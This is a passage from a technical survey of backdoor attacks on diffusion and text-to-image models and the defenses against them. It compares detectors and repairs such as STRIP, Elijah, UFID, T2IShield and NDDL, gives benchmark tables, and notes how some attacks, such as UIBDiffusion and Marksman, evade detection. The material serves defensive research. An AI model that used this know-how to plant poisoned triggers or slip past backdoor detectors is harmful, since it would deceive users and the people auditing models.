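STRIP checks individual inputs while a classifier is in use. The defender blends the input with $N$ clean images, classifies each blend and computes the average entropy of the predictions,

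$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{nk}\log_2 p_{nk}$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to label $k$ for blend $n$. Blending usually makes the prediction for a clean input uncertain, so its entropy is high. A strong trigger survives the blending and keeps producing the target label with high confidence, so the entropy is low. With ten labels, the entropy is 3.32 bits if all are equally likely, and about 0.11 bits if one has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest equally.

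A generator outputs a picture instead of label probabilities, so STRIP can't compute the entropy it relies on. But its underlying idea also applies without labels, since an input may contain a trigger when small changes to it don't alter the output as they normally would. Guan and colleagues' detector for diffusion models uses this idea by measuring how similar the pictures generated from the changed inputs are to one another.

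One reason Guan and colleagues give for why earlier methods of checking a classifier's inputs don't transfer to image generators is that the target may be any picture of a certain class or concept, so triggered outputs can differ from one another. Their results support this. The BadT2I attack can turn motorbikes into bicycles, and the bicycles vary as much as pictures from clean prompts do. Measuring how similar the pictures were to one another hardly separated triggered prompts from clean ones until Guan and colleagues also compared each picture with its prompt.

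The other reason is that generators accept several types of input. A defender can perturb a noise input by adding more noise, or an image by blending it with another, but can't average two sentences. Perturbing inputs is still possible, but each type needs a different perturbation.

Choosing a perturbation for prompts is also difficult. STRIP works because blending a clean image with another easily changes the prediction. A clean prompt for a dog should produce a dog from almost any starting noise, so if the defender changes only the noise and classifies the pictures, the predictions for clean prompts will have low entropy too. The perturbation has to change what the prompt requests without disabling the trigger.

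Guan and colleagues compared their detector only with other defenses for diffusion models. They argued against the classifier methods but didn't measure how badly an adapted version of STRIP would do. The extra computation is also a problem, though not a decisive one. Testing an input with 100 perturbations takes 100 passes through a classifier, but 5,000 passes through a diffusion model that uses 50 denoising steps.

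### Looking for outliers within a class

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are methods for finding poisoned examples in a classifier's training data. Both compare the network's internal features for images with the same label, which should be similar. If an attacker has labeled stop signs containing the trigger as speed-limit signs, the network's features for them may differ from those for real speed-limit signs.

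To compute spectral signatures, the defender takes the feature vectors $h_i$ of all images with one label, subtracts their mean $\bar h$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. The images with the highest scores

$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

are the suspects. Activation clustering instead divides the feature vectors for each label into two clusters. A small, well-separated cluster suggests poisoning.

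Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images with a given label are poisoned, and their average features are a distance $d$ from those of the clean images. The poisoning adds variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ along the line between the two averages. If this is large compared with the ordinary variance in every direction, $v$ will point roughly along that line and the poisoned images will tend to have high scores.

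The training set of an unconditional diffusion model has no labels, so the defender must treat it as one large class. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, they make up 9.1% of that class, but about 1% of a dataset of 50,000. For the same distance $d$, the variance they add falls to about an eighth. The ordinary variance probably rises, because the class now contains every kind of picture. Both defenses can still run, but on a weaker signal. If the target is one fixed image, though, the defender can look for many identical copies.

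A defender can use captions in place of labels if the captions repeat. In the data that Pan and colleagues poisoned, all pictures in a class had the same caption, so the defender could group them by caption. Most real captions are unique, so the defender would first have to group them by subject.

These methods also need the training data, which a person who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have, whether the model is a classifier or an image generator. This limitation therefore doesn't explain why a defense would transfer poorly.

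### Pruning and further training

Pruning doesn't depend on output labels, so it should transfer to image generators more easily than defenses that do. Fine-pruning, for example, measures how active each neuron is on clean images and removes the least active ones, on the assumption that some neurons are active only when the trigger is present. In a diffusion model, the defender could do the same and monitor image quality instead of accuracy. The defender would also have to combine activity from many denoising steps, since a neuron may be active in some steps and inactive in others.

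Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights. If a neuron has weights $w$, bias $b$ and input $u$, ANP changes its output to

$$\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,w^{\top}u + (1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation function. It chooses $\delta$ and $\xi$ for each neuron to do as much damage as possible within a set perturbation budget. The method rests on the hypothesis that a backdoored classifier changed in this way will start predicting the target label for everything. The defender then prunes the most sensitive neurons.

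Chou and colleagues tested the hypothesis on BadDiffusion models with poisoning rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. If the hypothesis also holds for diffusion models, the perturbed model should produce the target picture, so they measured the MSE between the model's output and the target. They first had to modify ANP because relative changes of the form $1+\delta$ made the gradients explode. They limited the absolute size of the factors instead, and also replaced the optimizer. The table gives the lowest error in five epochs, followed by the error after the fifth.

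| Poisoning rate | Learning rate 0.00005 | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.030 / 0.106 | 0.114 / 0.163 |
| 20% | 0.064 / 0.064 | 0.031 / 0.106 | 0.037 / 0.106 |
| 50% | 0.047 / 0.047 | 0.013 / 0.106 | 0.071 / 0.106 |

Chou and colleagues say that the error "explodes" when the learning rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002. This best describes the model with 5% poisoning, whose error rose in every epoch at the higher rate. But the lower rate wasn't stable either. Five of the six runs at these two rates ended with the same error, 0.106. Chou and colleagues show that the output of one of these five had collapsed to a black picture, so 0.106 is probably the error for that picture.

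The higher learning rate didn't always fail. Elsewhere, Chou and colleagues report lowest errors between 0.027 and 0.060 at that rate with 5% poisoning, depending on the perturbation budget. But a defender couldn't have picked out the best epoch or budget, because computing the error requires the true target. The experiment shows that this version of ANP is an unreliable way to recover a hidden target. Chou and colleagues report no results for a pruned model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether pruning would have removed the backdoor.

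An and colleagues tested a simpler repair. They trained three backdoored BadDiffusion models further on 10% of the clean data, but the attack success rate stayed close to 100% in each. This is probably because clean training examples almost never resemble triggered noise, so training on them does little to change how the network responds to the trigger. Missing labels can't explain the failure, because an unconditional diffusion model trains without labels. Classifiers can have a similar problem, as Gu and colleagues' retrained traffic-sign network did.

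### Running STRIP on generated pictures

Pan and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the claim of poor transfer. Three classifier defenses worked better on pictures from their poisoned diffusion models than on the poisoned training images. The defenses were STRIP; Cognitive Distillation, which finds the smallest part of a picture that preserves the classifier's output; and FCT, which measures how much a picture's features change when the picture is transformed.

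They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random picture with the trigger scores as more suspicious than a random one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the results for ImageNette with the faint Hello Kitty trigger and 10% poisoning.

| Detector | Training images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.859 | 0.971 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 0.584 | 0.723 |
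| FCT | 0.702 | 0.799 |

Pan and colleagues compared the two sets of images 54 times, using different datasets, triggers, poisoning rates and detectors. Detection was better on the generated images every time, though sometimes by only 0.001.

These scores measure how well the detectors recognized pictures that contain the trigger. To run STRIP, Pan and colleagues first trained an ordinary image classifier on the poisoned data, and it learned to connect the trigger with the target label. They then used STRIP to test the generated pictures on that classifier. STRIP was therefore still defending a classifier, and it didn't examine the diffusion model or identify the prompt that produced the pictures.

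The method also works only because this attack puts the trigger in the output. BadDiffusion instead outputs a cat or a hat, and a classifier trained on ordinary photographs would have learned no shortcut for either image, so STRIP would have nothing to detect. Pan and colleagues' result helps someone who can train both a diffusion model and a classifier on a suspicious dataset, but not someone who has only downloaded a generator.

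Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to trigger amplification, the higher share of triggers among generated pictures. But AUROC compares one random picture of each kind, so having more triggered pictures doesn't raise it by itself. The pictures must also have become easier to tell apart. This may be because some generated pictures show a real garbage truck with the trigger on it. Both the truck and the trigger point to the same label, which should make the prediction harder to disturb.

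A diffusion model that takes class names as input can also classify images by comparing its denoising errors for different class names. Neural Cleanse could in principle search this classifier for a trigger, and might find one that the model associates with a class, as in Pan and colleagues' attack. It couldn't find BadDiffusion's trigger, because BadDiffusion attacks unconditional models, which take no class names.

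Using the model as a classifier also allows a defense that isn't available for ordinary classifiers. Pan and colleagues found that the trigger area of a picture has a high denoising error under every class except the target, and this error counts against the correct class. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, ignoring the largest 10% of the error values cut the attack success rate from 97.0% to 39.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.8%.

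### A classifier attack with many targets

If classifier defenses fail on generators only because generators lack labels, they should work on any classifier. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, present a classifier attack that defeats several of them. The attacker can choose a new target label for every input. A separate network $g$ takes the image $x$ and the chosen label $c$, and produces a faint pattern to add to the image:

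$$T(c,x) = x + g(c,x), \qquad \|g(c,x)\|_\infty \le 0.05$$

Doan and colleagues train this network together with the classifier so that $f(T(c,x)) = c$ for every label $c$. At 10% poisoning, the attack succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of triggered images across four datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

They then tested four defenses:

- Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index below 2 on every dataset.
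- STRIP found similar entropies for clean and triggered images.
- Spectral signatures did not clearly separate 500 triggered images from 5,000 clean ones.
- Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy considerably more than it lowered the attack success rate.

Neural Cleanse probably failed because the attack gives every label a trigger. In the earlier example with ten labels, a pattern of size 20 stood out because the other labels needed much larger ones. If all ten needed patterns of about 20, none would be an outlier. Neural Cleanse therefore needs a finite list of labels, most of them free of triggers, so some of its difficulty with generators would remain even if they had labels.

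The other failures are weaker evidence about variable targets, because Marksman's triggers are also faint and different for every image. Blending two images equally, for example, halves a trigger that changed each pixel value by at most 0.05. STRIP may therefore have failed because blending made the trigger too weak to work, which could also happen in an attack with a single target.

Doan and colleagues also built a simpler attack that could help separate these explanations. It uses a different visible patch for each label and succeeded on 95.1% to 99.6% of triggered images at 50% poisoning. STRIP should be able to detect these patches because each one keeps producing the same label. Neural Cleanse might still miss the backdoor because every label has a patch.

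Targets also vary differently in classifiers and generators. Marksman lets the attacker choose any label, but each triggered image has only one correct output. When a backdoor in a generator swaps an object for a bicycle, one triggered prompt can produce many different bicycles. Marksman is therefore a good comparison for Neural Cleanse, which compares possible targets, but a poor one for STRIP, which compares outputs for the same input.

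Varied targets are also much easier to achieve in a text-to-image model than in a classifier. At 10% poisoning, the attack with one patch per label succeeded on only 48.7% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In a text-to-image model, an attacker can use one trigger for all prompts, because the rest of the prompt and the starting noise vary the picture.

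### Which defenses still work in some form

Strictly speaking, only defenses that compute something from labels transfer poorly. The others can run on a diffusion model with varying amounts of adaptation.

| Defense | On a diffusion model | What a defender can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Inapplicable unless the model can act as a classifier | The search for a trigger, with a different loss |
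| STRIP | Inapplicable in its original form | The comparison of outputs after perturbing the input, which is weak for varied targets |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Applicable with training data, but probably weak without repeated captions | The search for unusual training examples |
| Fine-pruning | Applicable if image quality replaces accuracy | The search for neurons that serve only the backdoor |
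| ANP | Applicable after changes, but unstable on BadDiffusion | The search for sensitive neurons |
| Further training on clean data | Applicable, but ineffective on BadDiffusion | Further training that also includes a recovered trigger |

These judgments rest on different kinds of evidence. Neural Cleanse and STRIP are inapplicable by definition because their formulas use label probabilities or a loss computed from them. ANP and further training have been tested experimentally, but only on BadDiffusion, which has a fixed target image and a trigger in the noise. The entries for fine-pruning, spectral signatures and activation clustering are predictions based on how the methods work, and an experiment on a backdoored diffusion model could prove them wrong.

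## What defenses for diffusion models measure instead

Defenses for diffusion models look for backdoor effects that don't involve a label. Some look for a shift in the network's noise estimates, some for outputs that resemble one another too closely, and others for unusual activity inside the network. Several of these effects depend on the target. For example, a backdoor that always produces the same cat makes the outputs nearly identical, but one that turns pictures black and white does not.

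### Searching for a shift in the noise estimate

An and colleagues built Elijah to inspect a whole model before anyone uses it. The defender has the model's weights but needs no training images, and doesn't know the trigger or the target.

Elijah relies on something that BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion have in common. In all three, adding the trigger to the starting noise shifts the network's output by a multiple of the trigger, and this shift leads the sampler to the target. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that causes such a shift at the first denoising step, $T$. It minimizes

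$$L(\tau) = \left\| E_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon + \tau,\, T)\big] - \lambda\tau \right\|$$

where $\epsilon$ is clean noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate. Averaging over many draws of noise cancels the random part of the estimate and leaves the shift. An and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on some of their models and found that 0.5 gave the best detection. BadDiffusion's training loss suggests why, since it teaches the network to overstate the noise by about half of the triggered image at the noisiest steps.

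A pattern of zeros would give a low loss for any model, because the network's average estimate for clean noise is about zero. A low loss alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, so Elijah also examines the pictures that the pattern produces.

### Measuring how alike the pictures are

Elijah adds the recovered pattern to 16 draws of noise, generates 16 pictures and computes their uniformity score, the average distance between two of them:

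$$S = E_{i \neq j}\,\|x_i - x_j\|$$

Despite the name, a lower score means more uniform pictures, and identical pictures score zero. A second measure, the total variation loss, is high for noisy pictures. This helps because the recovered pattern usually makes a clean model produce poor pictures, while an attacker's target is rarely noise.

An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. One version uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on the two measures. Its training data included clean models and models backdoored by a different attack from the one being tested. It was 100% accurate for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion and about 98% for TrojDiff. Another version needs only clean models and sets a threshold that flags 5% of them. The uniformity score was then 92% accurate for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 and 100% in the other six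 settings.

These results are weaker evidence about false alarms than about missed backdoors. An and colleagues used 80% of the clean models for training, which left at most about 30 for testing. Even if a detector flags none of 30 clean models, its actual false alarm rate could be nearly 10%.

Elijah can also repair a model. The recovered pattern often differs from the attacker's trigger but still sets off the backdoor, so the defender can train the network to ignore it. With $\epsilon_f$ for a frozen copy of the backdoored network, the repair minimizes

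$$\|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau, T) - \epsilon_f(\epsilon, T)\| + \|\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon, T) - \epsilon_f(\epsilon, T)\|$$

plus the ordinary diffusion loss on clean pictures. The first term makes the network treat noise with the pattern as clean noise, and the second keeps its response to clean noise unchanged. Without the ordinary loss, the attacker's trigger stopped working within 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. With all the terms, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 99% on average and FID rose by 3%. Pictures that the backdoored model had generated itself worked as well as real ones for this training.

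An and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about Elijah and tried to avoid the shift it detects, but these attackers failed to plant a working backdoor. UIBDiffusion, the later attack with an invisible trigger, did evade Elijah.

### When the target varies

Elijah's threat model assumes that the attacker wants one particular picture. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, argue that its consistency measure may look normal if the target is a distribution. They give no measured score for Elijah, but the mathematics of the uniformity score supports them. For two independent pictures $X$ and $X'$ from a distribution with covariance $\Sigma$,

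$$E\,\|X - X'\|^2 = 2\,\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$$

If the backdoor's target is a fixed image, the distance between pictures generated with the trigger is zero. If the target is a class such as horses, the distance may be almost as large as between clean pictures, because horses differ in color, position and background. For example, if differences between classes account for 5% of the variance in a model's clean pictures, restricting the output to one class of typical variety would remove only that 5%, and the root-mean-square distance between two pictures would fall by about 2.5%.

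This weakness comes from comparing raw pixels. Images of two different horses have few pixels in common, but an image encoder such as CLIP gives them similar features. A measure based on those features might detect a backdoor that produces varied horses.

### Perturbing one input

UFID, the detector of Guan and colleagues, uses such features. It checks individual inputs while a model is in use and needs only the generated pictures, not the weights. It adapts STRIP's idea to pictures in four steps:

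1. Make several variants of the input, four by default. For starting noise, add a little more noise with a weight of 0.01. For a prompt, append a random phrase such as "Iron Man".
2. Generate a picture from each variant and compute its feature vector $h_i$ with CLIP.
3. Combine the similarities of all pairs among the $n$ pictures into a score called graph density:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \cos(h_i, h_j)}{n(n-1)}$$

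4. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold set with 20 clean inputs.

The denominator is twice the number of pairs, so identical pictures score 0.5. The table gives the AUROC for telling triggered inputs from clean ones. The first four rows are for unconditional models of CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, and the rest are for Stable Diffusion with captions for celebrity faces and Pokémon.

| Attack | Target | First dataset | Second dataset |
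|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Fixed image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff | Fixed image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff | Class from outside the training data | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| TrojDiff | Class from the training data | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Target prompt attack | Whole prompt overwritten | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Target attribute attack | Style added | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Personalization | Object replaced | 0.82 | 0.81 |

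UFID detected a TrojDiff backdoor that produces varied horses almost as well as one that produces a fixed image. A clean CIFAR-10 model rarely produces several horses in a row, so a set of them suggests a backdoor. Such a set is weaker evidence in a text-to-image model, where every variant of a clean prompt for a horse should also produce a horse.

The graph density score alone did not detect BadT2I's object swap, which replaces motorbikes with bicycles. Guan and colleagues added a second score, which rises when the picture matches the prompt poorly according to CLIP. With both scores and 100 prompts per target, the AUROC was 0.94 for the object swap, 0.90 for a patch and 0.86 for a style. The second score is most useful when the target contradicts the prompt, as it does in the object swap.

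The choice of encoder also greatly affects the AUROC. For VillanDiffusion on the Pokémon data, it was 0.94 with a CLIP encoder but 0.64 with a similar network trained on ImageNet, whose features are probably less suited to cartoon creatures.

For unconditional models, the noise UFID adds may matter less than the sampler. The ordinary sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so clean pictures would vary even if UFID left the starting noise unchanged. With a deterministic sampler, changing the starting noise by 1% would probably change a clean picture very little, so clean inputs might look as suspicious as triggered ones.

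Guan and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to evade UFID by mixing clean pictures into the target. Detection became less accurate as the share of clean pictures grew, but the average MSE from the target soon exceeded 0.15, so they concluded that the attack had failed. This reasoning applies only when the target is a fixed image, because an attacker who would accept any picture of a horse can add variety without missing the target.

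### Attention maps that become alike

T2IShield examines a text-to-image model's cross-attention maps, one for each token in the prompt. A map records how much weight each part of the image puts on its token, averaged over the denoising steps. With a clean prompt for a dog on a bench, the maps for "dog" and "bench" should differ. In some backdoored models, a trigger makes the maps of all the tokens look alike, which T2IShield calls the assimilation phenomenon.

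Li and colleagues, who later developed their own detector, describe two versions of the test. The simpler version, FTT, measures the size of the maps' overall structure with a matrix norm and compares it with a threshold. The other, CDA, uses the covariances between maps to detect finer changes. T2IShield also tries to locate the trigger and repair the model by making the trigger equivalent to an empty string.

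Lin and colleagues plotted these maps for several attacks in their benchmark. The maps converged for the text version of VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed image, but remained distinct for EvilEdit, which replaces a dog with a cat. They suggest that such a precise change has little effect on the rest of the description. For example, the model still needs the word "bench" to draw a bench. They add that a defender could look for a finer mismatch, such as the map for "dog" falling on a cat.

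Detection can't depend only on how much of the prompt an attack overwrites. When Chen and colleagues tested SemBD, T2IShield detected nearly every triggered prompt if the target was a single object, but missed most if the target was a scene with several objects. Such a scene may keep the attention maps distinct even if the attack replaces everything the user requested.

### Results by target type

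Lin and colleagues also tested four defenses, but their tables cover only fixed images and object swaps. For fixed images, they report how much each defense changed the FID and the MSE between the outputs and the target. A higher MSE is better for the defender because the outputs are further from the target.

| Attack | Defense | MSE before | Change in MSE | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 0.020 | +0.34 | +0.36 |
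| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 0.030 | +0.13 | +1.53 |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 0.070 | +0.04 | +11.65 |
| InviBackdoor | Elijah | 0.095 | 0.00 | −39.26 |
| VillanDiffusion (text) | T2IShield | 0.001 | +0.16 | +35.74 |
| VillanDiffusion (text) | Textual perturbation | 0.001 | +0.08 | +109.99 |

Elijah moved BadDiffusion's outputs far from the target while barely worsening FID. It did not change InviBackdoor's MSE but greatly improved that model's FID, probably because the repair includes further training on clean pictures. A better FID after a repair is therefore not evidence that the backdoor is gone. Elijah's effect on TrojDiff is harder to judge. An and colleagues reported that Elijah removed the backdoor completely, while Lin and colleagues found that MSE rose by only 0.04. Judging whether that increase is enough would require the clean model's MSE from the same target.

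The benchmark's fourth defense, TERD, also reconstructs the trigger and then checks each noise input against it. TERD correctly classified all triggered and clean inputs for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion.

On object swaps, T2IShield lowered the ASR of all five attacks to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on clean prompts from 70.9–84.3% to zero. After the defense, GPT-4o apparently found nothing that the prompts had requested in any of the pictures. The zero ASR isn't evidence of a successful repair, because either T2IShield ruined the models or something went wrong in the evaluation.

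Textual perturbation, the method of Chew and colleagues, changes the prompt before the model reads it. Lin and colleagues used the version that replaces words with synonyms:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% |
| Target prompt attack | 96.8% | 100% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.3% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Replacing words with synonyms can break up a trigger phrase such as "beautiful dog", but it may leave a zero-width space in place. This could explain why the defense failed against BadT2I, but not why the attack became twice as successful.

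### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors for text-to-image models mostly measure how the network responds to a prompt during denoising, and don't require the outputs to be alike. NaviT2I, from 2025, masks the tokens of a prompt one at a time and measures how much masking each one changes neuron activity in the early denoising steps. It adjusts for how much the token contributes to the prompt's meaning, since an important word should have a large effect. A token whose effect is still unusually large may be a trigger.

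SET, the April 2026 detector of Li and colleagues, multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\lambda QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary cross-attention. A larger $\lambda$ concentrates each position's weight on its highest-scoring tokens. For example, if two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, doubling the scores raises the first token's weight from 73% to 88%. SET records how far the result moves from that of ordinary cross-attention at different layers and steps. It learns the region of normal responses from a few clean prompts and flags prompts whose responses fall outside it.

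Clean prompts usually caused small, smooth changes, while triggered prompts caused larger and less regular ones. The difference appeared in models backdoored with four attacks, including IBA, whose triggers read like natural sentences. Across their experiments, Li and colleagues report an average AUROC 9.1% higher than the best earlier detector's, with especially large gains on triggers like IBA's.

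In September 2026, another group, Li and colleagues, presented NDDL, which learns how a normal denoising run develops. At each step, it summarizes the attention maps, the partly denoised latent and the noise estimate in a list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$. These include how concentrated the attention is and how much the noise estimate has changed since the previous step. A small network trained only on clean prompts predicts the next summary, $\hat r_{t+1}$, and the prediction error is

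$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\|r_{t+1} - \hat r_{t+1}\|^2$$

NDDL averages this error over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. A single average over the whole run would dilute a brief disturbance.

The researchers compared NDDL with four other detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. One of the four, STEDF, looks for patterns that backdoors leave across the network's weights and the denoising steps. The attacks included MasqLoRA, which hides the backdoor in a small add-on that users download to adapt a model; STEBA, which is designed to plant a backdoor with less computation; and Rickrolling, the text encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC.

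| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 0.714 | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.617 | 0.519 |
| T2IShield | 0.846 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.861 | 0.735 |
| NaviT2I | 0.969 | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.891 | 0.804 |
| STEDF | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.896 |
| NDDL | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.970 |

NDDL was best on four of the five attacks, and its lead was largest on STEBA. On BadT2I, none of its three kinds of information reached an AUROC above 0.63 alone, but together they reached 0.992. NDDL also did best on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture. Against Rickrolling on that model, its AUROC was 0.927, compared with 0.825 for NaviT2I and 0.401 for UFID, which tended to rate triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones.

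UFID did far worse here than in the tests of Guan and colleagues, where its AUROC against the two Rickrolling attacks was between 0.87 and 0.91. This may be partly because the later tests used prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. If those prompts are long and detailed, adding a short phrase changes the picture less, so clean outputs also stay similar.

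T2IShield did surprisingly well on EvilEdit. Its AUROC was 0.858, about the same as on Rickrolling, although Lin and colleagues had seen no convergence in EvilEdit's attention maps. They looked at a few example plots, so they could have missed a weaker statistical difference.

NDDL can also locate the trigger by replacing each token with words such as "the" or "some" and checking whether the score falls. It identified every token of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts when the trigger was one token and 89.2% when it was a whole sentence. For NaviT2I, the figures were 96.8% and 81.5%.

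### How researchers score a defense

Detectors and repairs need different measures. A detector gives each input or model a score, and AUROC measures how well those scores rank backdoored cases above clean ones, without requiring a threshold. Using the detector does require one, and a poor threshold can cause errors even when the scores rank cases well. Against BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, UFID's AUROC rounded to 1.00, but 7% of the inputs it flagged were clean and it missed 5% of the triggered ones.

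Tests with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs also make false alarms look less serious than they would be in use. Suppose a detector catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a balanced test, 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, a million prompts produce 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 9% of alarms are correct. The share of triggered prompts that a detector catches at a very low false alarm rate would be a better measure of its practical value than AUROC.

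The main measures of a repair are the fall in ASR and the loss of utility. Both are needed, since a model that produces only black pictures has an ASR of zero and an unrepaired model loses no utility. Utility loss can also vary between groups of models in ways that an average doesn't show. Elijah raised FID by 3% on average, but the change ranged from a 31% reduction for latent diffusion models to a 17% increase for two other groups. A detector reduces utility when it blocks clean prompts, but FID doesn't measure this loss because the calculation excludes the blocked pictures.

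### Testing across targets

Combining several attacks in one score can hide a complete failure on one type of target. If every attack is tested against the same clean inputs, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the separate attacks, weighted by the number of triggered inputs for each. A detector that is perfect on fixed images and no better than chance on styles would score 0.90 if 80% of the triggered inputs were for fixed-image targets and the rest were for style targets.

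Listing results by attack is better but doesn't isolate the effect of the target. EvilEdit and VillanDiffusion differ in their targets, but also in their triggers and in how they change the model, and any of these differences could make one easier to detect. NDDL reports results by attack and by type of trigger, which shows that it works on varied attacks, but not whether it detects BadT2I's patches, objects and styles equally well.

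The best evidence on whether a backdoor's target affects detection comes from attacks that change only the target. Changing TrojDiff's target from a fixed image to a class in the training data lowered UFID's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. Changing SemBD's target from one object to a scene made T2IShield miss most triggered prompts. Whether the target matters therefore depends on the detector, and a high score on fixed images doesn't show that a detector will work on other targets.
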